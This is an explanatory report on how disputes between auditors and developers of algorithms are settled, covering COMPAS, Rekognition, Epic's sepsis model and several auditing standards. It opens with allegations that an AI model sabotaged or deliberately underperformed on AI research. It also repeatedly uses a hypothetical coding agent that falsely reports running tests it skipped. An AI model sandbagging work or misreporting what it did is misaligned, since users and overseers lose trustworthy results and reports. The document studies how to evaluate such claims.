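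The evidence about AI research is thinner. One developer compared two image models. The one built with Claude still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Neon worked after 4,000. Arbus replied that the comparison was unfair because the Neon session had started from Claude's work, and asked for the session records. Another user got Claude to confess to sabotage. Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric* reports that Drew Breunig, a software founder, objected that a chatbot may apologise even when its original decision was justified.

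Anthropic's denial would be more credible if the company had not hidden the safeguards in Fable 5 five months earlier. According to Playtech, Anthropic acknowledges that it trained Fable 5.2 to be less capable at some work that could speed up AI development, though it says ordinary programming is unaffected. A researcher who gets poor results from that model may therefore be seeing a deliberate limit, overcaution or an ordinary mistake. To tell these apart, an evaluator could give Fable 5.2 and a rival model the same AI research tasks, along with ordinary tasks of equal difficulty. Each model would attempt the tasks many times from the same starting code, and people would score the results without knowing which model produced them.

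## How were earlier disputes over commercial algorithms settled?

The dispute over Keeper's code is too recent to have been settled, but three older ones are fully or mostly settled. In each, outsiders reported that a commercial algorithm made too many errors or distributed them unfairly, and the developer replied that the outsiders had measured the wrong thing or measured it badly.

### COMPAS and the two kinds of error

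COMPAS is a score that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), treats the formula as a trade secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County over two years, and looked up who had been arrested again. Its main comparison covered 7,214 people. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score above 4 out of 10 as higher risk.

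ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that COMPAS rated 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among defendants who did reoffend, it rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black defendants.

Northpointe replied that a judge doesn't know who will reoffend. The judge sees a score and needs to know how often people with that score reoffend. By that measure COMPAS treated the two groups almost alike, because 63% of black and 59% of white defendants rated higher risk did reoffend. Northpointe said that the errors ProPublica had counted were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency", and that an unbiased score will produce such a gap in errors whenever the groups' scores are distributed differently.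 Outside researchers also defended the score in a rejoinder published by Community Resources for Justice.

Both sides' error rates come from the same counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| *ProPublica's measures* | | |
| Rated higher risk, among those who didn't reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
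| *Northpointe's measures* | | |
| Didn't reoffend, among those rated higher risk | 805 of 2,174 (37%) | 349 of 854 (41%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated low risk | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) |

The 45% and the 37% are easy to confuse because both percentages count the same 805 people. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica itself wrote that 45% of black defendants rated higher risk were misclassified, but the figure for that group is 37%.

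The coding agent's evaluator could run into the same problem. If the agent skipped the tests in 15 of the 200 trials and hid this in 12 of them, then 80% of its reports on untested work were false, but the developer would presumably quote the rate for all reports, which is 6%.

ProPublica accepted Northpointe's arithmetic but disputed its conclusion, arguing that the score looks fair to the judges who use it but unfair to the defendants it wrongly labels. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica much the same.

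### Why both measures can't be equal

Four groups of researchers, working separately, then asked whether a better score could satisfy both sides and found that it couldn't, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. The obstacle is the difference in base rates, the share of each group that reoffends. In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

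Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in group A and 300 in group B will reoffend. A score flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, but won't reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

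Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in either group, but a person who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Raising group B's false-positive rate to 40%, to match group A's, would mean flagging 280 people who won't reoffend. To keep flags equally reliable, the score would also have to flag 420 people who will, and group B has only 300. Lowering group A's rate to 17%, to match group B's, is possible but would make the rates of missed reoffenders unequal. The score would flag only about 129 of group A's 500 reoffenders and miss 74% of them, compared with 40% in group B.

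Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't also have the same FPR and the same FNR.

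Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability instead of a yes or no. The core of the argument is short. Let *x* be the average score of people in a group who won't reoffend and *y* the average score of those who will. If the scores are calibrated, meaning that people given a 30% risk reoffend 30% of the time and so on, then the group's average score must equal its base rate:

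*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*, which rearranges to *p* / (1 − *p*) = *x* / (1 − *y*)

Two groups with the same *x* and the same *y* must therefore have the same base rate, unless the score predicts perfectly, with *x* at 0 and *y* at 1. Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that even approximate fairness on every measure requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

The proofs ended the factual part of the dispute. Each side had described COMPAS correctly, so further testing would not have proved either wrong. The proofs didn't establish which measure should matter to a court. Some of the researchers called that an ethical question in a Washington Post article (2016).

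The proofs also do not show that the gap in Broward County had to be as large as it was. Chouldechova told ProPublica that she had reinterpreted the same scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. The share of correct predictions rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants and stayed at 59% for white defendants, so the same rating no longer meant the same thing for both groups. Northpointe was therefore right that some gap was unavoidable, but it had chosen which kind of equality to give up.

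Both measures also rely on arrests. If the police arrest black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the base rates are distorted, and no one can tell from either side's figures by how much.

### A mistake that both sides missed

ProPublica had made an error that seems to have gone unreported for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that ProPublica had removed people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended. This wrongly left 998 reoffenders in the data and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

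The error barely affected ProPublica's finding. The share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk doesn't depend on how many reoffenders are in the data, so the 45% and 23% figures didn't change. The correction weakened Northpointe's argument more. Among defendants rated higher risk, the share who had reoffended fell from 63% to 55% for black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants.

Northpointe had used ProPublica's data in its reply without noticing the mistake. The company had little reason to look for one that made its product seem more accurate than it was. An economist with no side in the dispute found it by plotting defendants' assessment dates, which he could do only because ProPublica had published its data.

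### What the courts did

In July 2016, two months after ProPublica's article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the case of Eric Loomis, who argued that he couldn't challenge his COMPAS score because its formula was secret. The court had conflicting evidence on COMPAS even apart from the question of race. A 2007 study for California's prison department had found no sound evidence that the score predicted reoffending by the state's inmates, while a 2010 study for the same department concluded that it was reliable. The judges cited ProPublica's finding, noted that Northpointe disputed it, and said they were in no position to assess the research.

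The Wisconsin Supreme Court let courts go on using COMPAS, but not as the deciding factor in whether an offender could be supervised safely in the community. It also required any report containing a score to carry warnings that the formula is secret, that no validation study had been completed for Wisconsin, that studies had raised questions about the scores of minority offenders, and that the tool must be rechecked as populations change. Equivant, which makes COMPAS, subtitled its announcement *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", which is accurate but leaves out the warnings.

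Northpointe told ProPublica that it had no comment on the mathematical papers, and Broward County officials said they had not changed how they used the scores. In *Algorithms in Judges’ Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues later compared more than 10,000 court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. They found that the score was associated with less confinement for both black and white defendants, but with a wider gap between them. Readers could draw opposite conclusions from that depending on whether they care more about the number of people in jail or about equality, which suggests why the choice of measure was so hard to settle.

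### Amazon Rekognition

The second dispute concerned software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In a 2018 study called *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested such products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of lighter- and darker-skinned people. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos. Amazon's product, Rekognition, got 8.66% of all faces wrong, including 31.37% of darker-skinned women but no lighter-skinned men. VentureBeat noted that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women was by then 1.5%.

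Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services (AWS), answered within days. AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* makes three objections:

- The researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses traits such as gender, and drawn conclusions about facial recognition, which matches one face to another and uses different technology.
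- They had used an outdated version, because Amazon had made large improvements in November 2018.
- They had not disclosed their confidence threshold, meaning how sure the software must be before its answer counts. Amazon recommended 99% for police work.

Wood added that Amazon had run the new version on more than 12,000 photographs and found no significant difference in gender classification among six ethnic groups.

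The first objection is correct about the technology, and the technology think tank ITIF supported it in *Note to Press* (2019). But the error rates were for gender classification, which Amazon also sold, so the objection doesn't refute them. It weakens only the inference that police using Rekognition to match faces would get similar errors. Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs to be checked for harmful bias, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.

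Amazon's objection that the researchers tested an older version is also accurate. They ran their test on August 21, 2018, three months before the improvements, so they tested what customers were using at the time. Repeating the test on the new version could have shown whether it still had the fault. Amazon came close to doing this. It used photographs from parliamentary websites to test face matching, but it tested gender classification on other photographs, which it sorted by ethnicity instead of skin tone. Its post gives no error rates for darker-skinned women, the group in dispute.

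The confidence threshold can change a measured error rate considerably. Raji and Buolamwini counted whichever gender the software scored as more likely, even when its confidence was low. IBM ran its own test modeled on Gender Shades, counted only answers above 99% confidence, and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini's rate for IBM was 16.97%, nearly five times as high. Both rates can be correct, because a high threshold leaves the hardest faces out of the count without making the software any better at them.

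A threshold also protects people only if customers use it. The Washington County sheriff's office, which used Rekognition, told a reporter, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold". Amazon had just written that it knew of no misuse by the police. The office's statement shows that a test at a 99% threshold would not have described how this customer used the product, though it is not evidence about Rekognition's error rates.

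At the end of 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published test results for 189 facial recognition algorithms. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The rates were often highest for African American women. It had therefore been reasonable to guess from errors in gender classification that the industry's facial recognition had similar problems, an inference Amazon had called misleading.

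NIST's tests did not settle the dispute over Amazon's Rekognition, because Rekognition was not among the algorithms tested. Wood had explained that nobody could download it for testing outside Amazon's own systems. Independent tests can settle a dispute about a product only if its developer makes that product available. NIST had also needed prompting to measure differences between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues point out that its regular tests had not done so before Gender Shades.

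Within seven months, all three companies in the first study had released new versions of their software. The difference in error rate between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Improvements that large, on the same photographs, make it unlikely that the original errors arose mainly because darker skin is harder to photograph well, which had been one innocent explanation. The gains on other photographs could be smaller, because the published study described how to rebuild the test and the companies may have tuned their software to this kind of test.

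In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racial justice, Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition for a year. IBM left the market, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to police until a federal law governed it. The audits had given campaigners and members of Congress figures to cite, but the protests were probably the more immediate cause.

### The Epic sepsis model

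In the third dispute, the auditors were at a hospital that already ran the product, whereas ProPublica and the Rekognition researchers had to work from outside. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it, but few independent researchers had published tests of it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

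Wong and colleagues' main measure was the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic's documents gave figures between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

At the alert level examined, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those (67%). It caught the other 843, so about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. Doctors had already recognised many of those cases. Only 183 of the patients the model caught had not received antibiotics promptly, so it could have helped with at most 7% of all sepsis cases.

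Epic replied that the study was hypothetical, because the researchers had left out the analysis and tuning a hospital should do before using the model. This is a fair point about the alerts, since a hospital can lower the alert level to miss fewer cases or raise it to reduce false alarms. But the 0.63 measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk, so changing the alert level could not have raised it to 0.76. Retraining the model on Michigan's patients might have, but then a hospital could not have relied on Epic's published figures to predict how the model would perform as delivered.

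Another possible explanation is that both sets of figures were accurate but the two sides had defined success differently. Sepsis has no single agreed moment of onset. If a developer dates it from when doctors begin treatment, a model can score well by picking up signs that doctors have begun to act. A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), supports this explanation. The model again scored about 0.62 when the researchers counted every prediction made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the model did about as well as a coin toss, so some of its apparent predictive ability came from information supplied by the doctors it was supposed to warn.

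In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported, from company documents, that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The new version used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The changes addressed the weaknesses outsiders had identified, though developers revise products for many reasons and Epic didn't describe the overhaul as an admission. The advice to retrain implies that performance figures from one set of hospitals may not hold at another.

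That caution applies to the audit too, because Wong and colleagues studied one medical centre and the original model may have done better elsewhere. Records from ordinary use settled how well the model worked in Michigan, and any other hospital that ran it could have made the same comparison with its own records.

### Three cases give no base rate

These disputes are too few to show that auditors are usually right. Raji and Buolamwini's measurements and those of Wong and colleagues held up well, and ProPublica's main error rates held up despite a mistake in its data. But even three clear wins from a random sample of disputes would be weak evidence, because auditors who were right only 37% of the time would still win three in a row about 5% of the time.

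The sample isn't random either. People remember disputes in which a well-known product turned out to have a serious fault, but rarely those in which an auditor withdrew a mistaken report. Suppose auditors are right in half of all disputes, and a dispute is nine times as likely to become famous if the auditor was right. Auditors would then be right in 90% of the famous ones. The bias can also run the other way, because a developer that accepts a finding and quietly fixes the fault leaves no dispute to remember. Nobody has collected all the disputes, or even a fair sample of them, so the size and direction of the bias are unknown.

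The claims in these three disputes were also unusually easy to check, because outsiders could compare the algorithms' results with arrest records, photographs of politicians and hospital charts that the developers didn't control. By contrast, no public record shows whether an AI agent intended to deceive its user.

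## What do established auditing standards require when the audited party disagrees?

Amazon and Epic could answer their critics however they liked, and the critics could accept or reject the answer. Older auditing professions have written rules for how far an auditor may rely on the audited party's word, what to do when the evidence contradicts it, and what to publish if the two sides still disagree.

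Financial audit has the most detailed rules. A company's management prepares the accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatements, meaning errors or omissions big enough to change a reasonable reader's judgement. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which most countries use in some form. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies.

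### What management's word is worth

A written representation is a signed statement that management gives the auditor as evidence. PCAOB's *Auditing Standards*, in the edition for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024, cover these statements in AS 2805. The chief executive and chief financial officer normally sign them. They confirm, among other things, that the auditor has received all the financial records and that there are no undisclosed side agreements. They must also disclose any allegations of fraud they know of, including those from former employees and short sellers. If management declined to correct errors the auditor found, the statement documents the disagreement by listing the errors and stating management's belief that they are immaterial.

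AS 2805 treats management's written representations as evidence but not as a substitute for the auditor's own work. ISA 580 has the same rule. In the New Zealand version, XRB's *ISA (NZ) 580*, written representations are necessary but never sufficient by themselves for any matter they cover. According to IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions*, the board began revising ISA 580 in 2004 partly because it was concerned that auditors relied on these representations too much.

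Sometimes an auditor has little evidence beyond management's own statements. AS 2805 gives the example of a company that plans to close a line of business, where only management knows what it intends. Similarly, an auditor may have little beyond the developer's word about what it meant to reward when training the coding agent, but can use the training records to check what the training actually rewarded.

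A signed statement can still be stronger evidence than an ordinary denial. Suppose the developer's head of research signs a statement that training never rewarded unverified reports of passing tests. Suppose also that every developer with a sound agent would sign, and so would 30% of those with a faulty one, some lying and others truthfully because their fault had a different cause. The statement would then lower a reader's estimate of the chance of a fault from 69% to about 40%, whereas the routine denial lowered it only to 68%. The assumed 30% depends on the penalty for signing a false statement. American law forbids officers of listed companies to mislead their auditors, but a developer that misleads an AI evaluator seldom risks a comparable penalty.

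If management refuses to sign the assurances the auditor requires, the auditor can't give a clean opinion and will ordinarily give no opinion or resign. Management also can't substitute a signed assurance for a necessary check. If it blocks the check, the auditor must report that the audit was incomplete.

### Following up a contradiction

Under the PCAOB's AS 1105, evidence includes information that contradicts management as well as information that supports it. When two sources conflict, the auditor must do the work needed to resolve the conflict and consider whether it affects other parts of the audit. ISA 500, the international standard on evidence, has a similar rule. If the evidence contradicts one of management's representations, AS 2805 also requires the auditor to reconsider how far to rely on the others.

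Auditors also need to corroborate management's explanations for anything significant and unexpected. PCAOB's *AS 2810* requires further work if an explanation is implausible, too vague to be useful or inconsistent with other evidence. A developer's explanation that "the instruction was ambiguous" would count as vague until the developer said which words the agent had misread and how.

AS 1105 also gives general guidance on which evidence to prefer:

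- Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it alone.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives through somebody else.
- Original documents are more reliable than copies.
- Data that the company produces needs a check for accuracy and completeness, or a check of the controls that are supposed to ensure them.

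By these rules, the coding agent's evaluator should repeat the 200 trials itself instead of accepting the developer's summary of an internal rerun, and should ask for the original command logs. Interviews with the developer's engineers would be useful but wouldn't be enough, since AS 1105 says that questioning a company's staff can't by itself support a conclusion about whether a control works. Interviewing 20 more engineers wouldn't help much, because more evidence of the same kind can't make up for its poor quality. AS 1105 also warns that people may carry out a procedure differently when an auditor is watching, just as a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested.

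In August, IAASB (2026) proposed stricter international rules on audit evidence through revisions to ISA 500 and two related standards. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the last quarter of 2027, so the existing ISA 500 still applies. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, summarises the changes in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information, not just consider it as they do now, and they might examine attributes such as authenticity and absence of bias. They also couldn't design their work in a way that favours evidence supporting management or leaves out evidence against it. The revised fraud standard has a similar rule, and IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) gives its effective date as December 15, 2026.

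These rules guard against auditors who are too kind to their clients, the usual danger when the client pays. An AI evaluator with a reason to find faults would also need a rule against leaving out evidence that supports the developer.

### Choosing an opinion

An auditor who can't give a clean opinion has three alternatives. IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* (effective for periods ending on or after December 15, 2016) bases the choice on whether the auditor found a misstatement or couldn't get enough evidence, and on whether the effects are pervasive. Pervasive usually means that the effects aren't confined to particular items in the accounts, or that those items make up a large part of the accounts.

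| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has enough evidence and finds a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a stated problem. In an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects them as a whole. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion and explains why.

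The auditor's decision to modify an opinion does not depend on whether management agrees. The auditor must tell the company's board in advance what the modified opinion will say and why, which gives the board a chance to produce more evidence. If that evidence doesn't change the auditor's mind, the opinion stands. The report must describe the problem and quantify it where practicable. If management has left out information it had to disclose, the auditor must publish that information, if this is practicable and lawful and the auditor has enough evidence about it.

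Management may also restrict the auditor's access to evidence. ISA 705 then requires the auditor to ask management to remove the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor must inform the board and look for another way to get the evidence. If there is no other way and the possible effects on the financial statements are pervasive, the auditor must resign if that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Before resigning, the auditor must tell the board about any misstatements already found that would have required a modified opinion.

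Suppose the coding agent's developer publicly claims that the agent reports accurately on its testing, and an evaluator audits that claim. If false reports continued under clear instructions but only in projects with very slow tests, the evaluator would qualify its opinion. If they continued in every kind of project, the evaluator would issue an adverse opinion. If the developer refused to supply training records, the evaluator's opinion would depend on whether it could get enough evidence another way, such as a rerun. If the developer also withdrew the tested version, making a rerun impossible, the evaluator would probably have to disclaim an opinion.

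AI evaluators would gain most from copying the disclaimer of opinion. Without it, readers may confuse "we found no fault" with "we couldn't look properly". ISA 705 also bars an auditor from softening an adverse opinion or a disclaimer by adding a clean opinion on one part of the same accounts. An evaluator following this rule wouldn't disclaim an opinion on the agent's honesty and then, in the same report, certify that the agent is honest about the length of its code.

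Whether a 6% rate of false reports is material depends on who will rely on the claim. Under the sample letter in AS 2805, an error of any size is material if it would probably influence a reasonable person's judgement. Some customers of the coding agent would find it worthwhile to rerun the tests even at a 1% rate. If those customers would otherwise have skipped the rerun, 6% is clearly material to them.

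### When the auditor leaves

A company that dislikes an auditor's opinion can look for a more agreeable auditor. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) makes this harder by requiring listed companies to explain an auditor's departure. The company must report the change publicly under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K within four business days, according to the law firm Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*.

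Item 304 of the SEC's Regulation S-K lists what a company must disclose when its auditor leaves. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the company has to say whether the auditor resigned, was fired or declined to continue, and whether its reports in the past two years contained anything other than a clean opinion. It must also describe any disagreement that the auditor would have mentioned in the audit report if it had not been resolved to the auditor's satisfaction. This includes disagreements in which the company eventually gave way. SEC staff guidance says the requirement covers disagreements from the start of the two most recent fiscal years to the day the auditor left.

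The company must then show the former auditor the disclosure no later than the day of filing and ask it for a letter to the SEC stating whether it agrees. If the auditor declines to write one, the company should disclose that too, according to other SEC staff guidance. Item 304 also requires disclosure if the company consulted the new auditor about the disputed matter before hiring it. These rules might change, because the SEC invited comments on all of Regulation S-K until April 13, 2026, according to JD Supra's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K*.

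If the coding agent's developer ended the evaluator's access after the 12 false reports and hired another evaluator, the public might never learn of the change or the reason for it. A rule like Item 304 would make both public within days. It would be less effective against a developer that sounded out five evaluators before hiring any of them, because no evaluator would be leaving and able to write a letter.

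### The right of reply

The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) standards for auditing American government programmes, known as the Yellow Book, require auditors to publish both their own conclusions and the audited party's arguments against them. Financial auditors publish their own opinion but not the client's objections. The current Yellow Book, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), applies to performance audits that began on or after December 15, 2025. It mainly changed how audit organisations manage the quality of their work, according to GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024).

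GAO's *Obtaining the Views of Responsible Officials* sets out what auditors should do with a draft report:

1. Ask the responsible officials for their views on the findings, conclusions and recommendations, and for any corrective action they plan.
2. Include the officials' written comments in the report, in full or in summary. If the comments were oral, write a summary and let the officials check it.
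3. Where the comments conflict with the draft, assess whether they are valid.
4. Change the report if the comments are valid and the evidence supports them. Otherwise, explain in the report why the auditors disagree.
5. If the officials refuse to comment or take unreasonably long, publish without their comments and say so.

GAO separates these views from technical comments, which correct facts or wording and don't dispute the method or the findings. In the coding agent case, the developer might show that in one of the 12 trials the agent ran the tests through a tool that the command log didn't cover. That would be a technical comment, and the evaluator would check it and change 12 to 11. The complaint about the ambiguous instruction challenges the method, so the evaluator would have to assess it, ideally with the rerun. If a clear instruction produced 2 false reports in 200 trials, the evaluator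 would rewrite its conclusion, but if it produced 10, the evaluator would print the developer's complaint alongside the rerun's result.

This procedure helps readers more than an opinion alone does, because they can see the objection and judge the answer. Its weakness is that the audited party sees the draft first and can press for softer language, while readers see only the final version. Brundage and colleagues want AI audits to give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. GAO's split between technical and other comments is one way to do that, though a determined developer could present a dispute over the conclusions as a factual correction.

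### Leaving the cause to the audited party

Many companies pay for certificates showing that their systems for managing quality, safety or information security meet an international standard. ISO 19011:2018 offers guidance on auditing management systems of any kind, and ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 sets requirements for the bodies that issue certificates. Under both, auditors are expected to discuss their findings with the audited organisation, try to resolve any disagreements about the evidence or findings, and record those that remain. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires auditors to refer disagreements still unresolved at the closing meeting to the certification body.

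The people who decide on the certificate can't be the ones who did the audit. If the client appeals, a third group has to handle the appeal. An auditor's finding can therefore be overruled inside the auditor's own organisation. The public can generally see whether a company holds a certificate, but not the audit report or the recorded disagreement.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the auditor to state which requirement the client failed to meet and give the evidence, but forbids the auditor from suggesting the cause or a solution. The client must analyse the cause and propose a correction, and the certification body decides whether these are acceptable. This rule keeps auditors from later auditing their own advice.

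An evaluator that followed this rule would write that in 12 of 200 trials the coding agent reported tests it never ran, but would not claim that the agent was being deceptive. The developer would then have to explain the false reports. That would prevent a good deal of overinterpretation, but it would also let the developer, which has the most to lose, explain them first. The arrangement works only if somebody competent tests that explanation, and a certification body that depends on its client's fees has a reason not to test it too hard.

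### Keeping the manufacturer out of the analysis

Aircraft accident investigators are responsible for finding the cause, so they can't leave that to the manufacturer. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the international rules in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation (13th edition, 2024). The country leading an investigation must send its draft report to the other countries concerned, including those where the aircraft was designed and built. Those countries have 60 days to send substantiated comments. The lead country must then either amend the report to reflect the comments or, if the commenting country wishes, append them. Manufacturers can comment through their own governments.

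Ethiopia didn't follow the rule in a dispute over the crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. A false sensor reading had caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. In their final report, published in December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators attributed the false reading to electrical faults that had existed since the aircraft was built.

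The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part because the aircraft was designed and built in the United States, agreed that the automatic system had helped cause the crash. But it thought that an impact, most likely with a bird, had broken off part of the sensor, and that the Ethiopian report covered the crew's response in too little detail. The report linked to an outdated version of the NTSB's comments instead of appending them. The NTSB published the current version a few days later, and French investigators published their own comments soon afterwards.

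Both governments had a stake in the outcome. Ethiopia owned the airline, and Boeing is one of America's largest exporters, although the NTSB had already criticised Boeing in 2019 for its assumptions about how pilots would react to such a failure. The two explanations of the sensor's failure predict different physical evidence, so readers who have both sets of arguments can judge the explanations against that evidence as well as considering motives. Readers have both only because the NTSB could publish without Ethiopia's permission. An AI evaluator couldn't have done the same if its contract gave the developer control over publication.

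In its own investigations, the NTSB is stricter with manufacturers. It makes the manufacturer a "party" because nobody else knows the aircraft as well, and the manufacturer's engineers help collect and check the facts. NTSB staff then analyse the facts without them. Parties may propose findings and a cause in writing, but the board decides. They can't release information from the investigation without approval. In June 2024, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company gave reporters non-public details about a door panel lost in flight, and its own view of the cause, while the investigation was still under way.

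This arrangement suits the coding agent dispute better than the accountants' rules do, because the two sides disagree about a cause. The developer's engineers would help the evaluator find and understand the training records, and could propose the ambiguous instruction as the cause in a written submission. They would not take part when the evaluator decided what the records meant. A party that helps collect the facts can steer investigators away from some of them, so the evaluator would still need to search the records itself.

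### Answering a recommendation in public

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, applies similar ideas to technology companies. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company met its obligations under the act, such as assessing and reducing the risks its service creates for society. The auditor then gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the auditor couldn't examine something, the report must explain why.

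If the auditor's opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has a month to adopt an audit implementation report. It may reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and say how else it will address any breach the auditor found. Under Article 42, the company must publish the audit report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential or security-sensitive passages, but it must send the European Commission and the national regulator the complete text and its reasons for each removal. The Commission isn't bound by the auditor's opinion or the company's reply. It can investigate for itself and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

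A platform audit's overall opinion can be misleading because, under the Commission's detailed 2024 rules, a negative conclusion on one obligation makes the whole opinion negative. Suppose an auditor checks 30 obligations, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each. A platform that met all 30 would still have a 79% chance (1 − 0.95^30) of a negative opinion. ISA 705 avoids this by reserving the adverse opinion for pervasive problems. Readers of a platform audit should therefore look at the conclusion on each obligation instead of the overall opinion.

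The duty to answer each recommendation is worth copying. For example, the coding agent's evaluator might recommend that the agent attach its command log to every report. The developer could refuse because logs can contain customers' passwords, and promise instead to add an automatic check that compares each report with the log. Readers could judge that reply, and a later audit could find out whether the check exists and works.

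### The regimes compared

| | Who speaks last | What the public sees | Who can overrule the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | The auditor, in its opinion; after a departure in the US, the former auditor by letter | The opinion and the reasons for any modification, but not management's arguments | Nobody can rewrite the opinion, but the company can replace the auditor, and regulators can discipline it |
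| US government audit | The auditor, who answers the officials' comments | Findings, comments and the auditor's answer | Nobody can rewrite the findings, but officials may decline to act on them |
| Management-system certificate | The certification body, or its appeal panel | Usually only the certificate | The certification body |
| Aircraft accident | The commenting country, in an appendix | The report and any appended comments | Nobody, though new evidence can reopen the investigation |
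| Large online platform in the EU | The company, in its implementation report | Both reports, without confidential passages | The European Commission, subject to the EU's courts |

How a reader should use the documents depends partly on who responded last. The audited party may have had a good but unpublished answer to an auditor's final rebuttal, and nobody has tested a company's final explanation by the time it is published. Former auditors' letters under Item 304 and accident appendices leave a factual dispute unresolved, but they let a reader know that it exists. Of the five regimes, Yellow Book reports give a reader the most information because they present the finding, the objection and a reasoned answer together.

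### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

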